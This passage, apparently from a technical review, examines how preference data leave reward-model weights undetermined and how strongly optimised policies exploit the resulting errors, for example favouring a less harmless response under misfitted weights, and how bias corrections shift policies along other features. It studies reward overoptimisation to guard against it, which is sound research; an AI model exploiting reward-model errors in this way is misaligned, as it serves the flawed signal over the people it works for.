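| (1.2, −0.6) | 1.5 | 1.2 + 0.72 = 1.92 | 87% |
| (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 − 0 = 1.5 | 82% |
| (2, 1) | 1.5 | 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 | 69% |
| (3, 3) | 1.5 | 3 − 3.6 = −0.6 | 35% |

C scores 0.8 higher than the alternative under the true weights but 0.6 lower under weights of (3, 3). Changing β would change the strength of the policy's preference but would not reverse it.

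Splitting the new difference vector into two parts shows how much of the reward gap the data determine:

(1, −1.2) = 1.28 × (1, −0.5) − 0.28 × (1, 2)

The first part lies in the span, so its contribution is 1.28 × 1.5 = 1.92 for all four sets of weights. The second part lies along the unidentified direction and contributes −0.28 × (w₁ + 2w₂), which is −1.12 for weights of (2, 1) and −2.52 for weights of (3, 3). The ridge estimate, (1.2, −0.6), makes this contribution zero. A developer who used this estimate would get a policy that chooses C too often, because the data provide no evidence for penalizing the extra loss of harmlessness.

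Near-collinearity has a similar effect. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.99, both true weights were 0.3, but the difference between the estimated weights had a standard error of 0.89. Consider a new pair in which one response is 1 point more helpful and 1 point less harmless. The true reward gap is zero, so the policy should choose each response half the time. If the estimated difference were off by one standard error, the policy would choose one of them 71% of the time.

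### Why optimisation favours such responses

Unusual trade-offs can matter even if they are rare, because training a policy raises the probability of whichever responses have the highest fitted reward, including those whose reward is high only because the weights are wrong.

Suppose the fitted weights are (1.5, 0), so the reward ignores harmlessness. For one prompt, the reference model produces response A 99% of the time and response D 1% of the time. A differs from response B by (1, −0.5), and D differs from B by (1.2, −2.5). The fitted reward advantage over B is 1.5 for A and 1.8 for D, but the true advantage is 1.5 for A and −0.1 for D. The table shows how often different methods produce D.

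| Method | Probability of D |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 1% |
| KL-regularised policy, β = 1 | 1.3% |
| KL-regularised policy, β = 0.1 | 17% |
| KL-regularised policy, β = 0.05 | 80% |
| Best of 10 samples | 10% |
| Best of 100 samples | 63% |
| Greedy choice | 100% |

An audit of 100 typical responses would probably include about one like D, and the fitted reward would be accurate for the rest. A strongly optimised policy, however, would produce D most of the time.

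A fitted reward is the true reward plus an error, so selecting responses with a high fitted reward favors both high true reward and large positive error. If the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed, with the same variance across candidates, then on average half of the selected response's advantage in fitted reward over the average candidate is error.

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) shows that a neural reward model with a small average error on the reference model's responses does not guarantee a good policy, because the exponential weighting in the KL-regularised policy magnifies errors where the reward is high. The analysis uses a simplified model in which the reward depends on one hidden direction and the data are noisy ratings, so it does not cover weights that comparisons leave unidentified.

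### Failure of maximum likelihood

Zhu and colleagues prove that a greedy policy based on maximum-likelihood weights can have an expected loss of at least 0.1, however many comparisons the dataset contains. The loss is the true reward of the best response minus that of the chosen one. Their example has one prompt, four responses and true weights of (−1, 0.1, 0.9):

| Response | Scores | True reward |
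|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

The third score is always zero. Its weight lets the three weights sum to zero, as the paper requires, without affecting any reward.

Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between responses 1 and 2, whose scores differ only on the second principle. The remaining comparison is between responses 2 and 3, which provides the only information about the first weight. Response 3 is better by 1 point, but a labeller at temperature 1 still chooses response 2 with probability σ(−1), or 0.27. When this happens, the estimated first weight is usually positive. The greedy policy then chooses response 1 or 2, each at least 1 point worse than response 4. To allow for unusual labels in the other comparisons, the proof also requires an event with probability at least one half when n is above 500. The expected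 loss is therefore at least 0.26 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.13.

More comparisons between responses 1 and 2 would make the estimate of the second weight more precise but wouldn't help estimate the first. The failure therefore comes from poor coverage. The two difference vectors span the first two dimensions, so the relevant weights are identifiable in the sense used here, and repeating both comparisons many times would reveal them. If even 1% of the dataset compared responses 2 and 3, the loss would disappear as the dataset grew. Without any such comparisons, the first weight would be unidentified, and maximum likelihood could return any value for it.

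### Penalising poorly covered directions

Zhu and colleagues propose a pessimistic method that avoids this failure. It starts with the maximum-likelihood weights ŵ and considers every weight vector within a distance f of them, where f is the error bound discussed earlier. It then values each policy at the lowest average reward that any of these weight vectors gives it, and chooses the policy with the highest such value. For a policy whose responses have average scores s̄, the value is

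(s̄ − v) · ŵ − f × ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (s̄ − v)‖

Here v is a fixed reference vector, I is the identity matrix, and Σ and λ are the same as in the error bound. The first term is the estimated reward relative to v. The second is a penalty that is large when s̄ − v points in a direction with little data.

In the four-response example, let v be the scores of response 3 and let n be 1,000. If we leave out the third score and set λ to zero, the multiplier on f is about 1 for response 4 and about 32 for responses 1 and 2. As n grows, f shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the multiplier for responses 1 and 2 grows in proportion to √n. Their penalty therefore stays roughly constant, while the penalty for response 4 goes to zero. Zhu and colleagues prove that the loss of the pessimistic policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

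In general, the method guarantees a loss of at most a constant times f × ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (s̄* − v)‖, where s̄* is the average score vector of the best policy. The data therefore need to cover only the direction from v to s̄*, not the bad responses, which the penalty already discourages. The same guarantee holds with any other policy in place of the best one, so the method does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

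The choice of v affects the penalty. If A has scores (6, 5) and B has scores (5, 5.5), their difference lies in the span of the training data, but neither score vector does. With v = 0, the method treats both responses as poorly covered. With v set to B's scores, it treats A as well covered. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common score vector in the data.

### What caution costs

A pessimistic method gives up any improvement that the data cannot confirm. In the running example, suppose a developer considers all the weights on the line from (0, −3) to (3, 3) possible, since they all fit the training data. The developer then values each response at its lowest reward advantage over B across those weights. Response E is 1.1 points more helpful than B and equally harmless.

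| Response | Difference from B | True advantage | Lowest advantage | Lowest advantage if no weight is negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −0.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C | (1, −1.2) | 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| E | (1.1, 0) | 2.2 | 0 | 1.65 |

If only B and C are available, the cautious developer chooses B and loses 0.8. If A and E are available, the developer chooses A, although E is both more helpful and more harmless. The penalty treats gaining and losing harmlessness the same, because the data do not show which is better. If the developer assumed that neither weight is negative, they would choose E but still reject C.

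The theoretical penalty can also be larger than necessary, because it grows with the largest reward gap the researchers allow. Lopsided choices carry less information, so allowing gaps of up to 4 makes the statistical part of the proof's error bound about 14 times as large as it would be for gaps near zero. The method also assumes fixed scores and a linear reward. Zhu and colleagues note that the method may not be directly usable with a neural network, and for nonlinear rewards their error bound includes a term that doesn't vanish with more data.

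### Removing one bias from a reward model

Correlated features also cause trouble when developers try to repair a reward model. Reward models often favour long responses, and a common remedy is to regress the rewards on length and other features over a fixed set of responses, then subtract the part due to length. On those responses, the corrected reward's length coefficient is zero and its other coefficients are unchanged.

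Lamparth and colleagues argue that this check reveals little about the policy that developers then train. They call it "reward bias substitution" when a correction shifts the policy along some other irrelevant feature without increasing the true reward. Their main theorem is that no score calculated on a fixed audit distribution, meaning a fixed source of prompts and responses, can distinguish a successful correction from bias substitution. This holds even if the evaluator knows the true reward.

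The proof uses three features, which could be length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone, while the reward model gives all three a weight of 1. The features are independent in the audit distribution, so a regression recovers these weights exactly. The correction changes the weight on length to 0 and leaves the other two at 1.

The effect on the policy depends on how the features vary together in the reference model's responses. If the features are normally distributed with mean zero and covariance Σ_ref, the KL-regularised policy for weights c has average feature scores Σ_ref c / β. Removing length from the reward therefore subtracts the first column of Σ_ref, divided by β, from these averages. The table shows four reference models with β = 1, where every feature has variance 1 and confidence and quality are uncorrelated.

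| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, correction, audit distribution and true reward are the same in every row, so every audit score is the same too, including ranking accuracy and results on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The paper cites a practical example from Ivison and colleagues (2024), in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy.

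The weights in this proof are fully identified, so the theorem concerns a separate problem from identifiability. Even when a change in the weights is known, its effects depend on which responses the policy can produce. "Substitution" is a slightly misleading name for the third row, where confidence falls along with length, but the definition counts any change in another irrelevant feature. If length and confidence had a correlation of −0.5, confidence would rise by 0.5, which is closer to what the name suggests.

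The proof requires the audit distribution to differ from the reference model's response distribution. If the two are the same and β is known, an evaluator can predict the policy's average scores by weighting each response by e^(r/β), normalised for each prompt. Lamparth and colleagues point out that this method is unreliable when the trained policy favours responses that the reference model rarely produces, such as response D.

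### The length-penalty experiment

To test this, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with GRPO on UltraFeedback prompts. They compared training without a length penalty to training with each of the two penalties mentioned earlier, using four random seeds per setting. The table shows the results for no penalty and the larger penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
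|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of open-ended questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and the model's sycophancy showed no statistically significant change. A developer who checked only response length and MMLU accuracy would have thought the penalty had worked.

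Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes. It is less clear whether the training pressure moved from length to confidence. Hedges add words, so a length penalty discourages them, and Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that reward models treat the absence of hedging as confidence. But stated confidence rose by only 0.04, and the much larger fall in accuracy could result directly from shorter answers. The researchers also set the size of the penalty by hand, so it may have been too large. The experiment covers only one language model and one reward model.

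Lamparth and colleagues also tested published corrections on five reward models. One, by Huang and colleagues (2025), estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the trend. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, it reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length across all responses from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, the four state-of-the-art reward models all ended with a negative correlation, which in three of them was stronger than the original. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five models ended with a positive correlation, which was stronger than before in the four state-of-the-art models. Best-of-n sampling chooses between responses to the same prompt, so correlations across all responses can be misleading here, as they are for principle scores. For one reward model, the correction reduced best-of-n accuracy on GSM8K by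 3.6 percentage points.

Length is also related to sycophancy. The researchers analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. After adjusting for the model and prompt, responses that took the person's side were 125 characters shorter on average (95% interval 109 to 140). A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy, although it did not clearly do so in the training experiment.

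### Testing on the policy's own responses

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on reducing biases in preference learning and found that none reported enough evidence to establish a successful correction. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. Another twelve measured an improvement in the trained policy but did not report what happened to a stated list of other irrelevant features. The remaining thirteen did not measure the change in the policy's true reward. Lamparth and colleagues introduced this demanding standard themselves, so falling short of it doesn't mean that a correction failed.

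The recommended remedy is to test responses that the policy itself produces. Researchers would use the original and corrected rewards for best-of-n sampling or a short training run, then compare the responses for correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy. They would repeat the test with at least two unrelated reference models. Reporting the spread of the rewards before and after the correction would help show whether a change in scale caused any difference in the responses. If the true reward falls, researchers can try weaker versions of the correction. An improvement at an intermediate strength would suggest that the full correction was too strong. If no strength helps, the correction may have removed useful information.

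The paper proves that such a test can distinguish the outcomes, but the proof follows almost directly from its definitions. It assumes that the evaluator can measure the true reward, which is usually the hard part. For factual questions, accuracy is a reasonable substitute. For a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, the evaluator would need to know the weights that the training data did not determine. The test also covers only the features that researchers measure, so a good result shows at most that the policy did not shift along those features.

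### Staying close to the reference model

One reply is that the KL penalty already limits the damage. Zhu and colleagues describe it as a practical form of pessimism, because it keeps the policy close to the reference model's responses. This works best if the training comparisons are between typical responses from that model, because responses with unfamiliar trade-offs are then rare and the penalty keeps them rare. In the earlier table, the policy with β = 1 produced response D only 1.3% of the time.

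The penalty would also reduce the loss in Zhu and colleagues' four-response example, but only partly. Suppose the single comparison between responses 2 and 3 goes wrong, n is large, and the reference model gives all four responses equal probabilities. The reference model's average true reward is −0.45. A greedy policy gets −0.9, and the KL-regularised policy with β = 1 gets about −0.74, which is still worse than no training.

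However, KL divergence does not measure how well the training comparisons cover the policy's responses. In the first example of this section, the reference model gave B and C equal probabilities. The policy that chose C 69% of the time and the one that chose it 35% of the time both had a KL divergence below 0.08 from the reference model, so a limit on KL divergence would not have distinguished them.

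In the normal-distribution model, the loss depends on β. Suppose the fitted weights are (1.5, 0) and the true weights are (2, 1). On new prompts, the reference model's helpfulness scores have a variance of 1, its harmlessness scores have a variance of 9, and their covariance is −2.5. A response that scores 1 point higher on helpfulness then typically scores 2.5 points lower on harmlessness.

| β | Change in helpfulness | Change in harmlessness | Change in true reward | KL divergence |
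|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.5 | −3.75 | −0.75 | 1.125 |
| 2 | +0.75 | −1.88 | −0.38 | 0.28 |
| 10 | +0.15 | −0.38 | −0.08 | 0.011 |

A stronger penalty makes the loss smaller but never turns it into a gain. The loss is proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, so reducing the divergence to a quarter only halves the loss.

Other theoretical results are mixed. Lamparth and colleagues cite Kwa and colleagues (2024), who show that a KL penalty can fail when reward errors are heavy-tailed (extreme errors are relatively common). This is less of a concern with a linear reward whose scores run from 0 to 5, because its error is bounded, although the bound can be large if the fitted weights are far from the true ones. They also cite Laidlaw and colleagues (2025), who prove a guarantee for one way of restricting the policy. In the length-penalty experiment, β was 0.02 in every run, and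 accuracy still fell. A larger β might have prevented this.

A large enough β would prevent almost any harm by leaving the reference model nearly unchanged. But it would also prevent improvements in the directions that the data determine, whereas Zhu and colleagues' penalty is small in those directions. Higuchi and colleagues find a similar trade-off in their simplified model, where lowering β increases the potential reward but magnifies errors in the learned reward. Only a limited range of β values keeps the total loss small, and that range narrows when the reward model is trained using an imperfect preliminary reward.

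## Data and assumptions that pin the weights down

A KL penalty can limit the harm from undetermined weights, but determining them requires more data or further assumptions. Resolving one ambiguity usually leaves the others unresolved.

| Ambiguity | What can remove it |
|---|---|
| Collinear principle scores | Comparisons whose difference vectors point in new directions |
| Overall scale | Preference margins in known units, if they vary in the right way |
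| Prompt-only shifts | Absolute labels such as "safe", or an option to reject every response |
| Learned scores that can mix | Scores fixed in advance for every principle |
| Disagreement hidden by pooling | Repeated questions to the same person, or best-of-three choices |
| Potential shaping | Behaviour in several sufficiently different environments |

### How many labels a new direction needs

Identifying the weights of K principles at a known temperature requires K linearly independent difference vectors. In the running example, every comparison was a multiple of (1, −0.5), so weights of (2, 1) and (3, 3) fitted equally well. A pair of responses with equal helpfulness and a 1-point difference in harmlessness distinguishes them, because labellers would choose the more harmless response 73% of the time under (2, 1) and 95% under (3, 3).

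With 27 such labels for these two candidates, the chance of a wrong conclusion is below 5%, whichever is correct. The researcher would conclude that the weights are (3, 3) if labellers chose the less harmless response at most three times. On average, they would choose it about seven times under (2, 1) and about once under (3, 3).

Candidate weights that are closer together take more labels to tell apart. Distinguishing (2, 1) from (1.8, 0.6) takes roughly 300 labels, and estimating the harmlessness weight to within 0.2 with 95% confidence takes about 490. Precision also depends on how the labels are divided between directions. If 990 of 1,000 labels are on (1, −0.5) and 10 are on (0, 1), the standard error of the harmlessness weight is 0.71. An even split reduces it to 0.10.

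Researchers can choose this division before they collect any labels. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of the average of d dᵀ. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses this design because it also minimises the worst-case variance of a predicted reward gap, by a 1960 theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz. This version of the design treats every label as equally informative, although a label carries less information when one option is much more likely to be chosen.

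The best design also depends on the goal. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) compares the uncertainty about each reward gap with the size of the gap, so pairs with an obvious winner need less precision. This suits a greedy policy, which only has to rank responses correctly, but recovering the weights also requires knowing the sizes of the gaps.

### Query bases

Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, study tasks in which each action's reward is a separate free parameter. They define a query basis as a smallest set of comparisons that determines the rewards, apart from constants that always cancel. For 16 actions at one step, 15 comparisons are enough if the choice probabilities are known exactly.

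Without noise, a researcher who fixes the comparisons in advance may need all 120 pairs of the 16 actions. One who chooses each comparison after seeing the earlier answers can sort the actions, which takes on the order of 16 × log₂ 16 = 64 comparisons. In the worst case, leaving out one necessary comparison makes the error as large as the whole range of possible rewards.

With noisy choices, some bases need far more labels than others. Drago and colleagues rate a basis by its index, the smallest value of p(1 − p) among its comparisons, where p is the choice probability. The index is highest when the basis pairs each action with the next best one. The table shows two bases for responses A, B and C, which have rewards of 3, 1.5 and 0, with 500 labels per comparison.

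| Comparisons | Index | Standard error of A − B | Standard error of B − C | Standard error of A − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with B, B with C | 0.149 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| A with B, A with C | 0.045 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

The order of the rewards is unknown beforehand, so the paper's algorithm starts with every pair and gradually discards those that cannot belong to a nearly optimal basis.

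Its emphasis on near-even comparisons does not carry over directly to principle weights. Under weights of (2, 1), labellers split evenly on the difference vectors (1, −2) and (0.01, −0.02), but the first provides 10,000 times as much information about the weights because it is 100 times as long. When two responses differ on only one principle, the most informative comparison is far from even. If harmlessness has a weight of 1, for example, the most informative difference is about 2.4 points, where labellers choose the better response 92% of the time.

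In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) study teachers who rank essays by comparing pairs. They warn that choosing pairs adaptively, based on earlier outcomes, can bias the estimates, and their proof of convergence relies on choosing some pairs at random.

They also found that replacing 30% of outcomes with coin tosses hardly affected the ranking at moderate noise levels. Weights are less robust. In the running example, the same replacement would reduce them from (2, 1) to about (1.3, 0.7), but their ratio would stay close to 2.

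### Rewriting one attribute

If no existing pair of responses differs only in harmlessness, a developer can ask a language model to rewrite a response to change only its harmlessness. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls ideal rewrites of this kind intractable and uses approximations meant to change other attributes as little as possible.

*RATE* (2024) demonstrates the difficulty by using a second rewrite to reverse the first. If the rewriter had changed only the intended attribute, such as sentiment, the rewards would have returned to their original distribution. They did not, so the rewriter must also have changed something else, such as grammar or tone.

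A rewrite that also changes scores on other listed principles is still useful if the researcher rescores both versions. Suppose a rewrite adds 1 point of harmlessness but removes 0.3 points of helpfulness. With weights of 2 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, the reward gap is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. A researcher who assumed d = (0, 1) would estimate a harmlessness weight of 0.4 instead of 1. Rescoring both versions gives d = (−0.3, 1), which together with (1, −0.5) still determines both weights. Rescoring can't correct for changes to unlisted attributes, which distort the estimated weights as any other missing principle would.

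### Ratings

People can rate each response on each principle, as the clinicians who compared medical answers did. These ratings supply the scores, so only the weights have to be learned from the choices.

Overall ratings show how much better one response is than another. If a labeller gives A 15 more points than B out of 100, and gives the more harmless of two equally helpful responses 10 more points, the weights are (20, 10) in rating points. The ratio of these weights doesn't depend on the logistic curve, but calculating it this way assumes that a 10-point difference means the same everywhere on the scale. Each rating difference gives only one equation along d, so ratings make the estimates more precise but don't solve collinearity.

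### Margins

Strength-of-preference labels can help separate the weights from the temperature. Suppose labellers report whether one response is better than another by at least a known margin c, measured in units of reward. The log-odds of a "yes" are then (w · d − c) / τ. For d = (1, −0.5), weights of (2, 1) at temperature 1 and (4, 2) at temperature 2 both give an 82% chance of a "yes" with no margin. With a margin of 1, the chances are 62% and 73%.

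Khorasani and colleagues prove that, for a single prompt where each response has a free reward, known margins determine the scale unless each response can be given one number so that the differences between those numbers equal the margins in every comparison.

Suppose labellers compare A with B, B with C, and A with C. Margins of 1, 1 and 2 fail the condition because they are the differences between scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C. With these margins, rewards of 4, 2 and 0 at temperature 2 give the same log-odds (0.5, 0.5 and 1) as rewards of 3, 1.5 and 0 at temperature 1. Margins of 1, 1 and 1 satisfy the condition. Adding the first two log-odds and subtracting the third then cancels the rewards and leaves −1/τ, which determines the temperature τ.

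Real datasets almost never meet this condition within a prompt. Khorasani and colleagues found that it holds for none of the 6,765 prompts in their HelpSteer2 training data and only 12 of the 22,756 in HelpSteer3, because most prompts have just one pair of responses.

A linear reward would relax the condition because it connects different prompts. The scale is then identifiable unless some weight vector h makes h · d equal the margin c for every comparison. For example, if two comparisons have d = (1, −0.5) and d = (0, 1), each with a margin of 1, then h = (1.5, 1) satisfies both equations and the scale is not identifiable. Adding a third comparison with d = (1, 0) and a margin of 1 makes the scale identifiable, because no h satisfies all three equations.

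Using strength labels as margins requires stronger assumptions. The theorem takes the log-odds at each margin as known, but an annotator who marks a response as "slightly better" provides only a category. The researcher must assume how much reward each category represents and that all annotators use the categories in the same way.

There is some evidence that the categories carry information. In HelpSteer3, Khorasani and colleagues checked how often one annotator agreed with the others when the others all preferred the same response. The annotator agreed 96.4% of the time when the others' preferences were weak and 100% when they were strong. However, stronger preferences could reflect either larger reward gaps or less noise, and this test does not distinguish between the two.

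### Written reasons

An annotator's written reason can reveal a principle the researcher would not have guessed. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HelpSteer2 in which a user writes a sentence containing nonsense words. Both responses ask for clarification, and the annotator prefers the longer one. The choice alone suggests a preference for detail, but the annotator explains that the shorter response seemed snarky and dismissive.

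Their method uses a language model to turn such reasons into general principles, then groups similar principles and summarises each group. It keeps the summaries that best predict people's choices. Survey participants preferred the resulting list to one that a language model inferred from choices alone. Bell and colleagues also add principles from people's general statements about AI, because annotators rarely mention a principle that models already follow.

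Reasons therefore help with missing principles, but they do little to pin down the weights. In the running example, suppose a labeller chooses A because it is "more helpful". Helpfulness makes the largest contribution to this choice under (2, 1), (3, 3), (1.5, 0) and (1, −1), so the reason rules out none of them. If the labeller writes "more helpful, although riskier", we could rule out the last two, but we still couldn't tell (2, 1) from (3, 3).

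Stated reasons also probably do not measure the same thing as the weights behind people's choices. Chen and colleagues, who studied the PRISM participants, cite decades of psychological research in which the weights people reported only partly matched those fitted to their judgements. In one experiment, people explained choices they had not made.

In PRISM, how closely an attribute's weight matched its stated importance depended on how the researchers measured the attribute. When a participant rated an attribute one standard deviation more important, its weight rose by an estimated 0.00 rating points if the researchers used a single text feature, 0.33 if they combined features to predict participants' perceptions, and 0.85 if they used other participants' perceptions of the model. A weak match can therefore occur because the researcher measured the wrong thing, not because people misjudge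 their own priorities.

Specific requests were more informative about specific features. Participants who made more requests for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length 0.78 rating points less weight per standard deviation, compared with an average weight of 5.56. However, the coding rules found such requests from only 7% of participants and probably missed most of the indirect ones.

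AI judges can also report their own weights. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers fine-tuned language models on choices generated from random weights, so the models could not guess the weights from common sense. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) summarises the results for two models, whose reported weights had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove their choices, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for reports from models without this training. The reports are informative, but if the weights and reports were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the standard deviation of our uncertainty about a weight by only 13%. Further training made the reports more accurate.

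### Reporting what the data determine

When some directions remain unidentified, readers can't tell this from a single weight vector. In the running example, the researcher could instead report that w₁ − 0.5w₂ is 1.5, with a confidence interval, and that the choices provide no information about w₁ + 2w₂. If the weights are non-negative, the researcher could also report the range found earlier for helpfulness's share of the total weight, from one third to all of it.

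Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, show how to make an unidentifiable model identifiable by setting the part of the weights along every unidentified direction to zero. This leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. Here the result is (1.2, −0.6), the same as the ridge estimate, and the negative sign of the second weight is just as uninformative.

Their rank condition also covers linear assumptions about the weights. If a researcher assumes that a point of helpfulness is worth two points of harmlessness, then w₁ = 2w₂, and the estimate is (2, 1). If the true weights are (3, 3), the estimate is still (2, 1) and fits the data perfectly. The researcher should therefore report the assumption along with the estimate.

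### Bayesian Pairwise Merging

A Bayesian method can produce a whole distribution over the weights. Shen and colleagues do this in Bayesian Pairwise Merging, their method for blending single-reward models. The method starts from the standardised and rescaled difference vectors described earlier.

The weights and the temperature have independent priors. The weights are non-negative, sum to one, and follow a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, so each of the L rewards has an expected weight of 1/L. The researchers set the spread of the Dirichlet distribution for each task before seeing any choices, based on how the reward differences vary together. The temperature has a median of 2, and its logarithm follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

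The method combines this prior with the Bradley-Terry probabilities of the observed choices and samples weights from the resulting posterior. It then blends the models in proportion to the average sampled weights. If there are no observed choices, it blends them equally. Comparing the spread of the samples with the spread of the prior shows how much uncertainty the choices have removed.

The table shows how often nominal 90% intervals contained the true values of w/τ, and how wide the intervals were, in the simulations mentioned earlier. In those simulations, both the prior and the choice model were correct.

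| Intervals | Coverage, 10 comparisons | Width | Coverage, 25 comparisons | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Pairwise Merging | 88.9% | 0.176 | 89.2% | 0.191 |
| Prior alone, ignoring the choices | 89.8% | 0.171 | 89.9% | 0.171 |
| Maximum likelihood, refitted to resampled data | 53.1% | 11.1 | 61.6% | 9.0 |

Good coverage doesn't test the model, for the reason given in the second row. If the true weights come from a known distribution, an interval covering the middle 90% of that distribution will contain the true weight 90% of the time, even without data. Correctly computed 90% posterior intervals must also contain it 90% of the time, on average, in simulations that use the same prior and model of choice. This coverage is a useful check on the computation, but it doesn't show that real people's weights follow the prior or that their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

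Doubling the concentration of the Dirichlet prior used in the fit, so that it no longer matched the simulated weights, reduced coverage for the weights to between 71% and 77%. The higher concentration pulls the weights closer to equality, and even 100 comparisons were not enough to correct for it.

The blended models can be useful even if the weights are uncertain. With 100 comparisons per user, simulated users preferred the personalised blend to an equal blend in 64% to 92% of decided cases, depending on the task. But in all three tasks they preferred the maximum-likelihood blend to the Bayesian one, although the maximum-likelihood weights varied more between samples of choices. Users' satisfaction with the output is therefore weak evidence that the weights are accurate.

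### Checking a dataset

Researchers can detect most of these problems with a few calculations. For example, a dataset might contain 1,000 comparisons at temperature 1, 990 with d = (1, −0.5) and 10 with d = (0, 1). Labellers choose A in 82% of the first group and the more harmless response in 7 of the other 10.

1. Compute the rank of the difference vectors. Here it is 2, so both weights are identifiable. If the rank is lower than the number of principles, find the unidentified directions and report only the combinations that the data determine. If an AI judge supplies the scores, have it score a sample twice, because its errors alone can produce full rank.
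2. Put the scores in comparable units and compute the eigenvalues of the average of d dᵀ. For an eigenvalue λ and n comparisons, the standard error along the matching unit eigenvector is at least 2/√(nλ). The smaller eigenvalue here is 0.008, so this standard error is at least 0.71, whatever the labels turn out to be. Variance inflation factors show which individual weights suffer.
3. Fit the weights without a penalty and compute intervals for both the weights and their well-determined combinations. The 95% interval for w₁ − 0.5w₂ runs from about 1.3 to 1.7, but the interval for the harmlessness weight runs from about −0.5 to 2.2. If the estimates keep growing as the software runs, check whether the labels are separable.
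4. Refit the model to resampled data, drawing whole prompts or whole people if they contribute several comparisons. In about 5% of resamples here, none of the three choices against the more harmless response would appear, and the weights would have no finite estimate. Also refit with different penalties or priors to see how much the weights depend on them.
5. Test the model on a kind of comparison left out of the fit, such as d = (1, 0), with several labels per pair. A choice frequency that the fitted weights cannot explain would count against the linear Bradley-Terry model, however narrow the intervals are.

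If the weights will be used to train a policy, the researcher should also score some of that policy's responses and check that their difference vectors lie in directions the data covers well.
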